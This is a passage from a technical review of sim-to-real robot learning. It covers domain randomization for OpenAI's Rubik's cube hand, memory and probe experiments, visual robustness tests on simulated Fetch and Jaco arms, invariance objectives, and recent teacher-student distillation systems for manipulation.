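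The face angles were harder to estimate from camera images. The centre sticker of an ordinary cube looks the same after every quarter turn, so the team cut a corner out of each centre sticker to make the turns visible. The fingers and palm also hid much of the cube. The estimator therefore gave a full angle only for the top face, and a hand-written program kept track of the others. With cameras alone, the best policy completed on average less than half as many subgoals as it did with sensors. When every sensor trial was paired with every camera trial, the sensor trial did better in 78.5 of the 100 pairings, counting ties as half.

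The team also tested the policy with disturbances that were not part of training. They put a rubber glove on the hand, tied fingers together, covered the hand and cube with a blanket, and poked the cube with a plush giraffe. The policy still completed several flips and turns in each case, but the team did not measure how much its performance fell.

### Irpan's critique

The announcement started an argument about what the hand had achieved. According to The Next Web's *Why a robot that can solve Rubik's Cube one-handed*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called OpenAI's blog post misleading for using the word "solving", while Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, complained of "bad faith criticism". Alex Irpan, who had tried domain randomization himself, thought the use of a solver hardly mattered, since it does not make the manipulation any easier. He was more troubled by the sensors,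 because the 60 per cent success rate depended on them and he could not find this stated anywhere in the blog post.

Irpan also argued more generally that randomizing friction and mass will never prepare a policy to handle two magnets if the simulator leaves out magnetism. He noted how much work the team had put into making the simulated hand resemble the real one. After they added tendons and pulleys to the model and recalibrated it, the average number of face rotations on a simplified cube rose from 4.8 to 14.3. Irpan concluded that most of the progress came from learning how to set up a Rubik's cube simulator, and that better randomization had contributed little.

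The block experiment is the best evidence that the randomization ranges themselves matter. Both policies trained in the same recalibrated simulator, and changing only the ranges raised the median on the real hand from 1 to 11.5. The evidence from the cube is weaker. The equally trained policies averaged 1.8 and 3.8 subgoals, and the much larger gains came in runs lasting months, during which the team also improved the simulator, the algorithm and the network. Between the "XL" and "XXL" policies, the average rose from 17.8 to 26.8 while the entropy rose only from 0.467 to 0.479, so wider ranges cannot explain much of that gain.

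Akkaya and colleagues partly compensated for forces missing from the simulator. In each episode, a network with random weights disturbed the policy's actions and pushed on the cube, so that training included patterns of force that nobody had designed. They found that this worked better than training an adversary to cause failures. This method makes a policy tolerate a wider variety of disturbances, but the real missing force may not resemble any of them. Irpan's minor claim that the algorithm never narrows a range is mistaken, because step 4 does so when performance is poor.

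Irpan also thought it wasteful to train without any real data, since even a few real samples can help. In the more recent *FINGR*, Liang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on 435 successful layer turns that people had performed on a real robot by remote control, with no randomized simulation. The robot solved all ten scrambled cubes it was given, in an average of about 137 seconds. The cubes were smaller (2×2×2) and carried coded markers, the hand had touch sensors, and the robot could put the cube down on a table to change its grip. The result shows that real demonstrations can be enough for a related task, but it doesn't show how well randomization would have done on that task.

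### Identifying the environment from experience

A policy can cope with varied physics in two ways. It can find one cautious way of moving that works acceptably with every cube, or it can work out what the present cube is like and adjust. The second way requires memory, because no single observation reveals how heavy or slippery the cube is. The useful information lies in the history of observations and actions, and the best action depends on

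p(λ | o_1, a_1, …, o_t)

the probability of each setting of the hidden parameters given everything so far.

Akkaya and colleagues suggested that a network of limited size cannot memorize a separate solution for each environment when the range of training environments is wide enough, so it may instead learn a general procedure for identifying the one it is in. They call this emergent meta-learning, and control engineers call it online system identification. The network's weights stay fixed while the robot runs, and only the contents of its memory change. The argument is suggestive, but it doesn't rule out that the network learns a cautious way of moving, which also wouldn't require memorizing separate solutions. Only experiments on the memory can distinguish the two.

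The first clues came from the earlier block-turning system, where Andrychowicz and colleagues compared a recurrent policy, which has memory, with memoryless policies, all trained with full randomization. On the real hand, the recurrent policy reached a median of 13 consecutive rotations. The memoryless policies reached medians of 3.5 when the critic had memory and 3 when it did not, and they often got stuck until time ran out. In a simulator without randomization, both kinds reached the same performance in the same time, so the memoryless network could learn the task and fell behind only when the environment varied.

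One reason for caution is that the team collected the three sets of real trials at different times, and the robot changed between repairs. Such changes can matter a lot. When OpenAI ran the 2018 recurrent policy again on its updated hand in 2019, the median fell from 13 to 2. The other reason is that removing all randomization also removed the sensor noise. Memory helps a policy average out noisy readings, so its advantage in the randomized simulator may not have come from identifying the physics.

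Other robots show a similar pattern. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017), varying the physics in training made memoryless policies for pushing an object with a Fetch arm more robust, but they still could not do the task consistently. A recurrent policy and a memoryless one given recent history did about equally well in simulation, but the recurrent one did better on the real arm.

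In *Learning Memory-Based Control for Human-Scale Bipedal Locomotion*, Siekmann, Valluri and colleagues (2020) trained policies for Cassie, a two-legged robot, in simulations that varied 61 physical parameters. They tested the policies in simulation under ten new settings of those parameters. Recurrent policies, which have memory, walked for the full 40 seconds under every setting when trained with the variation. Memoryless policies trained with the same variation averaged 22.1 seconds, and recurrent policies trained without it averaged 23.5. On the real robot, all the recurrent policies trained with the variation walked for at least 40 seconds, while those trained without it did not transfer reliably. Without the variation, memory had mostly helped the policies fit one simulator more closely.

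### Erasing memory and changing the physics

Akkaya and colleagues also interfered with the Rubik's cube policy during trials. In 10,000 simulated trials of repeated flips, they measured how long each flip took and how often the policy failed. Without interference, the policy became faster with experience. The first flip took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which settled at roughly 4 seconds, and most failures came early. The team calculated the times only from trials that reached 50 flips, so that losing difficult cubes along the way would not explain the speedup. Quarter turns gave comparable results.

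After the 10th and 30th flips, the team made one of three changes.

In the first experiment, the researchers erased the policy's memory without changing the simulated world. The next flip took longer, and the policy then sped up again. Since only the memory had changed, the policy must have been using something stored there. The delay was smaller than at the start of a trial, probably because the cube was already in a convenient position in the hand. Part of the slow start therefore comes from awkward starting positions, so the 1.6 seconds overstates the time spent identifying the environment.

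In the second experiment, Akkaya and colleagues left the memory alone and drew new values for all the physical parameters. Flips again slowed down and then recovered, but the policy failed more often than it did after losing its memory. They attribute this to the policy continuing to make movements suited to the old physics. If so, outdated information did more harm than no information, as one would expect of a policy that had adjusted to a particular cube. But a cube that suddenly changes size or friction in mid-grasp may slip whatever the policy remembers. Changing the physics and erasing the memory at the same moment would have helped to separate the two explanations, but the team did not report such a test.

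In the third test, the team locked one random joint in the hand. Failures jumped, then gradually became rarer as the policy adjusted, but it never did quite as well as in trials where the joint was locked from the start. The team suggested that the memory may have become fixed in a state suited to a working joint, or that the policy may simply have had at least ten fewer flips in which to learn about the broken one.

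These interventions are stronger evidence than the success rates because they show that the memory affects behaviour and that the policy adapts during a trial. They don't show which facts the memory contains, because erasing it removes any estimate of the cube's size along with the averages of noisy readings and any record of how far the policy had got in its current movement.

### Probes of the hidden state

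Both OpenAI teams trained probes to find out what the memory contained. In 2018, Andrychowicz and colleagues found that a probe could use the memory after 5 seconds of handling to predict whether the block was larger or smaller than average, and it was right in 80 per cent of cases. This was a fairly fine distinction, because the simulated blocks had varied by no more than 5 per cent from the standard size. But a probe could reach the same score by classifying the largest 30 per cent and the smallest 30 per cent of blocks correctly and guessing for the rest.

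Akkaya and colleagues repeated the test with four parameters. In the block task, size ranged from 46 to 64 mm, mass from 23 to 179 grams, gravity from 6 to 14 m/s², and the simulator's time step from 0.05 to 0.15 seconds. The probe, a small network with one hidden layer of 64 units, predicted whether each parameter was above or below its average. At the first step it did little better than chance. Accuracy then rose quickly, to over 80 per cent for size but only 50 to 60 per cent for mass. The team suggested that size matters more to the task than mass. Consistent with this, the memory of the block policy, which tosses the block around, held more information about mass than that of the Rubik's cube policy, which moves more deliberately.

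A second probe divided the range of sizes into eight equal bins and gave a probability for each. With no information about size, its uncertainty would be 3 bits. The uncertainty fell by about 0.9 bits within 5 seconds and later settled near 2 bits, equivalent to a choice among four equally likely bins, or half the range. Akkaya and colleagues inferred that the policy stores only as much as it needs. Alternatively, the noisy observations may have contained no more information about size, or the probe may have been too small to detect everything the policy stored.

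The probes also provide some evidence on whether randomization causes the policy to acquire this information. When applied to four versions of the block policy, trained with increasing amounts of randomization, they predicted block size with accuracies of 68, 75, 79 and 83 per cent. But the more heavily randomized versions had also trained for longer. Akkaya and colleagues also do not state whether they tested all four on the same range of sizes. If they tested each policy on the range used in its own training, the more heavily randomized versions had an easier test, because large differences in size are easier to detect than small ones.

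OpenAI also did not probe a policy trained without randomization for comparison. A recurrent memory may hold some information about a robot's physics because the physics affects the observations, even if it never varied in training. Probing a policy trained in a single fixed simulator would show how much of the probes' accuracy depends on randomization.

The probe results also lack a comparison with the current observation. The policy receives fingertip positions, and fingers on opposite faces of a large block are further apart than on a small one. Once the fingers have closed around the block, a probe might estimate its size from the current inputs alone. Accuracy would then rise over the first few seconds even if the policy accumulated no information. Training a second probe on only the current inputs would show how much the memory added.

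The probes show that the policy's memory contains the block's size, but even a fully controlled probe could not show that the policy uses it. Erasing the memory shows that the policy uses some of its contents, but not whether it uses the size. A patching experiment could test this by copying the part of the memory that encodes size from a trial with a large block into a trial with a small one, then checking whether the fingers open too wide. The copying would have to continue for several steps, since new observations would soon correct the memory.

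Despite these gaps, the two OpenAI systems offer the best early evidence that a policy can infer unobserved facts without labels for them. The policy learned what to remember from reward alone, improved within each trial, and slowed down when its memory was cleared. The pose estimator doesn't show this, because it learned to output the cube's pose from labelled images.

These facts, however, are physical ones that change which finger movements work. The randomized lights and cameras affected only the pose estimator, and the policy received the cube's position directly as an input. The part of the observation noise that stayed fixed for a whole episode was the closest thing to a camera problem that the policy faced, but Akkaya and colleagues did not probe the memory for that offset.

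## Fetch and Jaco arms trained from pixels and tested on changed scenes

Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019), in *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, trained policies on images using reward alone. OpenAI's hand policies never received an image, so they could not show what a policy learns about cameras and colours from such training. In the 2019 study, two simulated arms, a Fetch and a Jaco, had to reach for a red ball using the picture from a single colour camera, 64 pixels on each side. The policies earned a reward of 1 for coming within 10 cm of the ball's centre and nothing otherwise. There were no pose labels, and the critic shared the policy's network and therefore its inputs, so the policies could learn about the ball's position only through this reward.

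The team trained eight kinds of policy, one for each combination of arm (Fetch or Jaco), appearance (randomized or plain) and proprioception (with or without), using five random seeds for each. The randomization gave the robot, table, floor and sky new colours, textures and gradients at every time step. The ball stayed red, the lights and camera did not change, and training scenes contained no distractors. The Jaco's task was harder because its ball could be anywhere in a 40 cm cube, while the Fetch's ball lay within a 21 × 31 cm area of the table. The networks were small even for 2019, with two convolutional layers and an LSTM memory, and each trained in about a day on one graphics card. All the tests took place in simulation, so they measure tolerance of changed scenes, not transfer to a real arm.

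### Seven changes to the scene

Each test changed one thing about the scene and ran the policy on a fixed grid of ball positions, 80 for the Fetch and 250 for the Jaco. The arm had about three seconds to reach the ball, which limited accidental successes. The table gives the average success rates for three of the four kinds of Jaco policy.

| Change to the scene | What it tests | Not randomized, with proprioception | Randomized, with proprioception | Randomized, without proprioception |
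|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain simulator visuals) | Baseline | 99.5% | 99.1% | 65.0% |
| Yellow ball added | Reliance on shape | 45.1% | 98.7% | 64.0% |
| Red cube added | Reliance on colour | 25.8% | 97.0% | 63.6% |
| Dimmer light | Reliance on brightness | 58.7% | 44.2% | 47.3% |
| Noise on the image | Reliance on clean pixels | 47.8% | 89.6% | 57.5% |
| Reflective ground | Confusion by mirror images | 61.8% | 94.6% | 42.9% |
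| Camera moved 20 cm | Reliance on one viewpoint | 39.9% | 35.6% | 14.1% |
| Arm made invisible | Reliance on seeing the arm | 0.1% | 91.6% | 0.7% |

The yellow ball is a slightly harder test than it looks. Yellow in a digital image is red plus green, so a policy that used only the red channel would be unable to distinguish the two balls.

With proprioception, the randomized Jaco policies coped well with noise and reflections, although neither had appeared in training, but they did worse than the unrandomized policies in dim light. Training had varied the colours of surfaces but not the lighting, and the ball's shade of red was one of the few things in the picture that never changed. The policies may have come to depend more on that shade because everything around it kept changing. Later policies trained under varied lighting have held up better. In *VLK* (2026), a simulated humanoid tested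 under changed lighting and cameras walked successfully in 41 per cent of trials after training without visual randomization, and in 87 per cent after training with only the lighting randomized. *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer* (2025) reports that door-opening policies lost 15 to 30 per cent of their performance when the team stopped varying the lighting in training.

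### A second red object

The red cube gave the most striking result for the Fetch arm. With the cube present, policies with proprioception reached the ball in 24 per cent of trials when trained without randomization and 96 per cent when trained with it. The cube did little harm to policies without proprioception, whether or not they were trained with randomization. Dai and colleagues infer that a simple colour detector is good enough during training for a policy that receives the arm's joint positions, while policies without proprioception learned something slightly more sophisticated, presumably because they also had to find the arm in the image.

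*When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?* (2026) describes a related weakness in more recent policies. The experimenters froze the visual part of a policy that also received proprioception and trained a new output network on the visual features alone. The resulting policy succeeded in 45 per cent of assembly trials with objects in new positions, compared with 69 per cent when the original training had included a method for strengthening the visual features.

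Randomization could have helped a policy distinguish the ball from the red cube even though the ball's colour never changed. When the table and the arm can also turn red, colour alone no longer identifies the ball, and a policy does better if it also uses size and perhaps roundness. But no training scene contained a second small red object, so training did not penalize a policy for reaching for any compact red patch.

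The distractor seems to have stayed in one place during these tests. To check whether its position mattered, the team took the best of the five seeds for each kind of policy and tested it with the distractor in nine different positions. The results for policies with proprioception look very different from those in the first tests.

| Policy | Red cube, first test | Red cube, nine positions | Yellow ball, nine positions |
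|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch, not randomized | 24% | 35% | 75% |
| Fetch, randomized | 96% | 49% | 86% |
| Jaco, not randomized | 26% | 20% | 45% |
| Jaco, randomized | 97% | 46% | 91% |

Dai and colleagues conclude that the distractor's position has a relatively small effect, probably because the scores varied little among the nine positions. They don't explain why the randomized policies' scores fell by half. Seed choice cannot be the reason, because the best seed should have done better than the average of five. Clutter cannot explain much of the drop either, because success rates were still 86 and 91 per cent with a yellow ball in the same positions.

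The reported spread for the randomized Fetch policy is 0.10. If this is the standard deviation across the nine positions, the policy can't have scored much above 77 per cent at any of them, yet it still scored 96 per cent with the cube in the original position. Either the first test happened to put the cube where it did unusually little harm, or the two tests differed in some other way.

The randomized Fetch policy succeeded in 49 per cent of trials, but it may have reached for the ball less often than that and for the cube quite often, because a reach counts if it ends within 10 cm of the ball. An arm that always went to a cube in the middle of the target area would succeed in about 48 per cent of trials (a circle of radius 10 cm covers 314 of the 651 square centimetres), and one that always went to a cube in a corner would succeed in about 12 per cent. The Jaco result is easier to interpret.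 A sphere of the same radius fills less than 7 per cent of the larger volume in which its ball could appear, so most of its successes probably came from reaching for the ball.

Randomization improved robustness to the red cube, since the randomized policies did better in both sets of trials. But their advantage shrank from 72 percentage points to 14 for the Fetch and from 71 to 26 for the Jaco, so the 96 per cent figure is incomplete without the 49. The lower scores are more consistent with the training, because the ball's colour was a perfectly reliable cue in every scene and the randomized policies still seem to have relied on it heavily.

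### A moved camera and an invisible arm

Moving the camera by 20 cm brought the randomized Fetch policies down to between 9 and 15 per cent, but the unrandomized ones did even worse. On the Jaco, the randomized policies did worse than the unrandomized ones, with or without proprioception. With proprioception, the randomized policies reached 35.6 per cent and the unrandomized ones 39.9, a difference about as large as the reported spread. Without it, the randomized policies fell to 14.1 per cent, although they had started from a much lower baseline.

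The Fetch scores are lower than an arm would get by going to the middle of the target area every time, so these policies were going to the wrong places rather than reaching vaguely toward the table. Perhaps they had learned a fixed conversion from the ball's position in the image to a position on the table. Moving the camera by 20 cm could then shift the reach by roughly the same distance, which is twice the tolerance. Such a policy would track the ball correctly in the image but misjudge where it was in the room. Alternatively, the unfamiliar view may simply have produced poor actions, or part of the target area may have left the frame. A record of where the gripper went on each failed trial could distinguish these explanations.

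Randomizing colours does not train a policy to infer where the camera is. Policies trained with widely varied cameras handle changes in viewpoint much better. *AnyViewDex* (2026) reports success rates of 72.4 and 92.1 per cent on two simulated hand tasks under shifting viewpoints.

Making the arm invisible tests whether a policy locates its gripper by sight. Success rates fell to about zero for nearly every policy. The exception was the randomized Jaco policy with proprioception, which still succeeded in 91.6 per cent of trials, so it must have used its joint readings to locate the arm and the camera to locate the ball. The unrandomized Jaco policy received the same joint readings but succeeded in only 0.1 per cent of trials. The arm always looked the same during its training, so vision was as reliable as the joint sensors. When the arm's colours changed at every step, the joint readings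 were more reliable than vision.

This is good evidence that randomizing one input can shift a policy's reliance to another, but it did not happen for the Fetch, whose randomized policy with proprioception also failed when the arm disappeared. Dai and colleagues point out that the Fetch fills much of the image, so they cannot rule out that removing it made the image too unfamiliar for the policy to act sensibly.

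### Failure on the plain scene

The randomized Jaco policies without proprioception were almost perfect on new randomized scenes but reached only 65 per cent of the targets under the simulator's plain visuals. The best of the five seeds reached about 80 per cent. Dai and colleagues had expected the plain scene to be easy, since its colours lie within the range used in training. The gap remained when they changed the colours once per episode instead of at every step.

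A scene can lie inside the range of every random parameter and still be unlike anything in training. If a simulator colours each of an arm's six visible parts at random, it will almost never give all six the same colour, yet a plain arm may look like that. Dai and colleagues note that the Jaco's uniform appearance makes it hard to see. Randomized surfaces may have made the arm easier to see by giving neighbouring parts contrasting colours, and the policy may have learned to use those contrasts. This is a guess, but it is consistent with the gap vanishing when the policy received the arm's joint positions directly.

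The result shows that varying the simulator over wide ranges isn't always enough to make the real world look like one more variation to the policy. It also matters which variations the simulator combines.

### Saliency maps that disagree with behaviour

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that influence a network's output. Dai and colleagues made theirs by covering one small patch of the image at a time and measuring how far the output moved:

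S(m, n) = ‖F(x) − F(x with the patch at m, n covered)‖

where F is the network and x the original image. They first blurred each patch, but some policies mistook the blurred spot for the target. They then filled the patch with the corresponding piece of an average image, to show the network roughly what it would expect to see there.

Even the improved maps predicted performance poorly. For policies trained without randomization or proprioception, the maps for both arms highlighted the distractors, yet the distractors badly disrupted the Jaco policy and hardly affected the Fetch one. Removing a distractor can change a network's output without changing it enough to send the arm to the wrong place.

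The opposite error also occurred. The map for the randomized Fetch policy with proprioception showed no reliance on seeing the arm, but making the arm invisible reduced the policy's success to zero. The policy may have failed because the image was unfamiliar, or the map may have missed the policy's reliance on the arm because the patches were too small. Each patch had a radius of only five pixels and left most of the arm visible, so covering one might have made little difference even if the policy needed to see the arm.

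Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found a similar problem in work on Atari games, where researchers had often used saliency maps to support unfalsifiable explanations. They recommend using the maps to form hypotheses, then testing each one by changing the game. The changed scenes provide such tests for the Fetch and Jaco policies, and when a map and a test disagree, the test is better evidence.

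### Memory

To test whether the policies used their memory, the team fixed the memory's contents at their average values and reran the policies on plain scenes. The unrandomized Fetch policies lost about 1 percentage point and the unrandomized Jaco policies lost between 5 and 8. The randomized policies lost far more. Without proprioception, Fetch fell from 98.3 to 65.8 per cent and Jaco from 65.0 to 42.2. With proprioception, Fetch fell from 99.7 to 83.8 per cent and Jaco from 99.1 to 74.6.

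This resembles what happened when OpenAI erased its cube policy's memory, but the physics never varied here, so the policy can't have been using its memory to identify friction or weight. It may have been using it to average over several frames. If a policy misjudges the ball's position by a different amount each time the colours change, averaging cancels much of the error, as it does with sensor noise. If so, the policy still made colour-dependent errors on individual images and used its memory to reduce them.

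The team didn't run this test on the policies whose colours changed only once per episode. Averaging would help those policies much less, because the error would stay the same throughout the episode, so a smaller loss in the test would support this account. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) found that changing the scene at every frame gave better transfer than changing it once per episode, but doesn't say whether memory was the reason.

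In a further test, resetting the recurrent layer to its original random weights did little harm to nearly all the policies. They may still have relied on memory, because a recurrent layer with random weights carries information from one step to the next, and the later layers can learn to use it.

### Mixed activations

Dai and colleagues also compared the policies' activations across the changed scenes. They projected the activations onto two dimensions and computed an entanglement score, which measures how thoroughly points from different scenes mix. For each point x_n the score compares the neighbours from the same kind of scene with all the neighbours:

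L = mean over n of −ln [ Σ_same exp(−‖x_n − x_a‖²/T) / Σ_all exp(−‖x_n − x_b‖²/T) ]

where T sets how close a neighbour must be to count. If all of a point's near neighbours come from the same kind of scene, the fraction is 1 and the score is 0. If seven equally common kinds of scene mix completely, the fraction is one seventh and the score is about 1.9.

Randomization raised the score in every layer. In the memory layer of policies with proprioception, it rose from 0.45 to 1.15 for the Fetch and from 0.66 to 1.37 for the Jaco. These scores correspond to a fall in the share of same-scene neighbours from about 64 to 32 per cent for the Fetch and from about 52 to 25 per cent for the Jaco. Without proprioception, the Jaco's score rose only from 0.68 to 0.73. Dai and colleagues take the higher scores as support for the idea that randomization makes policies "largely invariant to nuisance visual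 factors".

That reading is too generous because the score measures whether activations from different scenes occupy the same region, not whether the same ball position produces the same activations under each appearance. Activations from different scenes can be thoroughly mixed even if the same ball position produces different activations in each scene.

In the projections for Jaco policies with proprioception, activations from the moved-camera scenes mixed with those from normal scenes, yet the randomized policy succeeded in only 35.6 per cent of moved-camera trials. Activations from noisy scenes stayed apart, but the policy succeeded in 89.6 per cent of those trials. The mixing may have contributed to the moved-camera failures. For the arm to reach accurately after the camera moves, the network's activations have to reflect the change in viewpoint. If the network processes the new view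 as though it were the old one, its activations will look normal but the arm will reach for the wrong place.

### Separate representations for dark and light backgrounds

Slaoui, Clements and colleagues (2019) made the more direct comparison in *Robust Visual Domain Randomization for Reinforcement Learning*. They used a simple simulated task in which a policy sees images of a cart and must move it to keep a pole upright. The background colour is irrelevant to the task. In one experiment, they trained a policy on only very dark and very light backgrounds. They then recorded an episode and changed only the background colour of its frames, so that every state appeared with both kinds of background.

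The randomized policy's last hidden layer clearly separated the dark versions of the scenes from the light ones. The policy had trained on both, but its reward didn't require it to represent them alike. A network can earn the same reward by learning separate solutions for dark and light scenes.

A 3 × 3 grid world shows the same thing in behaviour. Two routes to the goal were equally good, and each observation included an irrelevant number, either +5 or −5. Randomized policies solved the task easily with both values, but in 14 per cent of cases they took one route when the number was +5 and the other when it was −5. These policies would have looked perfectly robust in a test that measured only success rates.

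Randomization reduces dependence on the background. Slaoui and colleagues measured how much a pole-balancing network's estimates of future reward varied when only the background changed. The standard deviation was 10.1 for a policy trained on a white background and 6.2 for one trained with randomization.

### Training for invariance

Slaoui and colleagues propose asking for invariance explicitly. Their policy acts only in the original environment, and training minimizes

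L = L_RL + λ · E ‖f(s) − f(φ(s))‖²

where L_RL is the usual reinforcement learning loss, f(s) is the activation of the last hidden layer, φ(s) is the same state with a random background, and λ sets the weight of the second term. That term penalizes any difference between the activations for the two images. A network that produced the same activations for every image would satisfy it completely, so the first term has to preserve whatever the task requires.

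The new method lowered the standard deviation of the reward estimates from 6.2 to 3.7, and in the grid world the policies always took the same route. It also made learning easier, producing a competent driver in a car-racing game where the background could be any colour, which ordinary randomization failed to do.

Slaoui and colleagues give a theoretical reason for it. If K measures how strongly the policy's action probabilities respond to a change in the image, and Δ is the largest difference between two images of the same state, then the expected rewards under the two appearances satisfy

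|η₁ − η₂| ≤ 2 r_max K Δ / (1 − γ)²

where r_max is the largest possible reward per step. Making the policy less sensitive to appearance therefore limits how much a new appearance can cost. The limit is loose, however. With γ = 0.99, the two totals could never differ by more than 200 r_max anyway, and the formula improves on that only if KΔ is below 0.01. The background would have to change the policy's action probabilities by less than one percentage point.

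Invariance within the training range did not extend to colours outside it. Slaoui and colleagues trained both kinds of policy on one half of the possible colours and tested them on greys from white to black. Both did poorly on the shades left out of training.

Mozifian, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer*, tried an invariance objective on a real Jaco arm. Their method treats two states as equivalent if they bring the same reward now and lead to equivalent states afterwards. It trains the network so that the distance between two encodings z_i and z_j matches the difference in predicted reward plus the difference in predicted consequences:

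‖z_i − z_j‖ ≈ | R(z_i) − R(z_j) | + γ W(P_i, P_j)

where P_i and P_j are the predicted distributions over next encodings and W is a distance between distributions. The colour of the table affects neither term, so two pictures that differ only in that colour should receive the same encoding.

In simulation, the method did better on unseen backgrounds than randomization alone, except on a window-opening task that no method learned reliably. On the real arm, two versions of it touched the target in 8 and 7 of 10 trials, compared with 5 of 10 for a policy trained on the same randomized scenes without an invariance objective. Even the larger difference could easily be chance (an exact test gives a p-value of about 0.35). The activations are more informative than the trial counts. The network trained without the objective grouped images by their estimated value and did not put equivalent states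 with different backgrounds near each other, even though it had trained on varied backgrounds. This agrees with what Slaoui and colleagues found on a much simpler task.

Designers can instead build the invariance into the policy's input. Ai, Wu and Hsu (2023), in *Invariance is Key to Generalization*, gave a navigation policy depth and semantic information extracted from the camera image. The policy trained only in simulated indoor scenes but worked in real indoor and outdoor scenes. As with OpenAI's block-turning hand, this success is partly due to the designers' choice of inputs.

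Later studies take up parts of this work without repeating the full comparison by Dai and colleagues. *VIGOR* (2026) trains simulated agents to keep their internal states consistent across appearances, and tests them under changed colours, backgrounds, camera positions and lighting. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) uses probes to check whether an invariance objective has worked. Probes for viewpoint, lighting and sensor noise came closer to chance. This shows only that the information is harder to read with a linear model, and some of it may remain.

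A policy that ignores the background completely may still rely on the wrong features of the target. Mozifian and colleagues use an earlier theorem from causal inference to show that training can identify the causes of reward if the experimenters intervene on every variable in the state, assuming the variables are linearly related to the reward. They and Dai's group both kept the target's appearance fixed in their experiments, because changing the colour of a goal that the task defines as red would make the images inconsistent with the reward. But a policy that reaches for anything red already ignores the table, the background and everything else that varied, so an invariance objective would not correct it.

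## Camera-based manipulation policies trained in simulation, 2024 to 2026

Training a policy on images by reward alone, as Dai and colleagues did, takes a lot of computation because the simulator has to render every step of a long trial-and-error search. Many recent projects with robot arms and hands use distillation instead. A teacher policy learns by reinforcement learning from the simulator's true state, and a student policy learns to copy it from camera images and proprioception while the simulator varies the lighting, textures and cameras. DextrAH-RGB, which Singh, Allshire and colleagues published in late 2024, applied this method to grasping with a multi-fingered hand, and several later systems use parts of it.

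### Copying actions and predicting positions

A common way to train the student is DAgger (dataset aggregation). The student controls the simulated robot, and the teacher supplies the action it would have taken in each state the student reaches, so the student also learns how to recover from its own mistakes. *AnyViewDex*, which adapts the DextrAH-RGB pipeline, weights each error by how precise the teacher's action is. In its simplest form such a loss is

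L_action = Σ_i (μ_i − μ*_i)² / σ*_i²

where μ_i is the student's average command for joint i, μ*_i is the teacher's, and σ*_i is the spread of the teacher's commands. An error of a given size counts 25 times as much where the spread is 0.1 as where it is 0.5.

This loss does not require the student to output an object's position. Some systems add a term that does:

L = L_action + λ ‖p̂ − p‖²

Here p is the object's true position, which the simulator supplies, p̂ is the student's prediction, and λ sets the weight of the second term. A small extra network computes p̂ from the student's internal activations and is not needed after training. DextrAH-RGB used an auxiliary loss of this kind, according to two of its successors. Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, cite DextrAH-RGB as the example they followed in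 making the student reconstruct object poses, and *AnyViewDex* compares its own variant, which uses position labels, to that of DextrAH-RGB.

The extra term uses labels to train the student to predict position, as OpenAI's separate pose estimator was trained to do. Finding the position in the student's activations is therefore no evidence that randomization or copying the teacher would have put it there without that term. The hand's policy received the estimator's output as an input, but the student does not act on p̂ directly, so its actions could depend on something other than the position even though training makes the position decodable.

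### What labels, a teacher and reward each penalize

Suppose a gripper that opens to 8 cm has to pick up a cube 4 cm wide, so it can be up to 2 cm off-centre and still succeed. The teacher moves the gripper straight toward the cube, by at most 2 cm per step. A policy in training misjudges the cube's position by 1 cm. Whether training corrects this error depends on the training signal and on how far the gripper is from the cube.

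| Training signal | Cube 20 cm away | Cube 1.5 cm away |
|---|---|---|
| Position labels | Penalized | Penalized |
| Copying the teacher | Not penalized, because the correct step is 2 cm either way | Penalized, because the step has the wrong length |
| Reward for a successful grasp | Not penalized | Not penalized, because the cube still fits in the gripper |

Reward therefore allows the coarsest estimate that still lets the robot complete the task. But it penalizes any misjudgement that makes the robot fail, while labels cover only the quantities engineers chose to label. For example, *AnyViewDex* labels the object's position but not its orientation, which the student has to learn by copying the teacher.

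What a student policy has reason to track also depends on what its teacher responds to. In *DemoGrasp* (Yuan, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the teacher receives the object's pose and shape once, at the start, and chooses how to shift and reshape a single recorded grasp. The robot then replays the result without reacting to anything further. Yuan and colleagues trained a student on rendered images of the successful replays, with random colours, textures, lighting and camera positions. It grasped 110 unfamiliar real objects with a success rate of 86.5 per cent, or 71.1 per cent for small, thin ones. To copy this teacher, the student has to work out where the object is and something about its shape. But the teacher doesn't adjust when the object slips or rolls, so copying it gives the student no reason to keep tracking the object during the grasp.

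### OmniReset

Yin and colleagues applied the recipe to three assembly tasks: inserting a peg, screwing a leg into a tabletop and fitting a drawer into its box. Their method, OmniReset, starts the teacher's simulated episodes from many arrangements of arm and object, including some where the task is nearly finished, so the teacher earns rewards often enough to learn. They then rendered 80,000 of the teacher's runs and trained the student to copy them using images from two fixed cameras and one on the wrist.

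The simulator varied appearance widely and viewpoint very little. It used 920 lighting environments and 957 textures, and gave untextured surfaces random colours. The fixed cameras shifted by at most 5 cm along each axis and turned by at most 2 degrees, while the wrist camera's limits were 1 cm and 1 degree. Because the objects' colours also varied, the student could not have learned to find the peg by its colour, the way the randomized Fetch and Jaco policies seem to have found their red ball. It had to rely mainly on shape and size.

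| | Peg | Table leg | Drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, in simulation | 95% | 94% | 90% |
| Student, in simulation | 55% | 44% | 84% |
| Student, on the real robot | 85% (35 of 41) | 56% (31 of 55) | 15% (8 of 52) |
| Student, on the real robot, first try | 22% | 44% | 6% |

A comparison policy trained on 100 real demonstrations succeeded only once on each task.

Oddly, the student inserted the peg more often in reality than in simulation, possibly because the real trials had lenient rules. A trial counted as a failure only if a person had to step in, and a program opened the gripper whenever the arm stood still for two seconds so that the policy could try again. Most of the successful peg insertions took more than one attempt. The 85 per cent success rate could therefore come from a rough estimate of the peg's position and repeated attempts, although retrieving a dropped peg requires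 the student to respond to where it landed. The drawer results provide little evidence about perception, because Yin and colleagues attribute the failures to small errors in controlling the arm while it flips the drawer.

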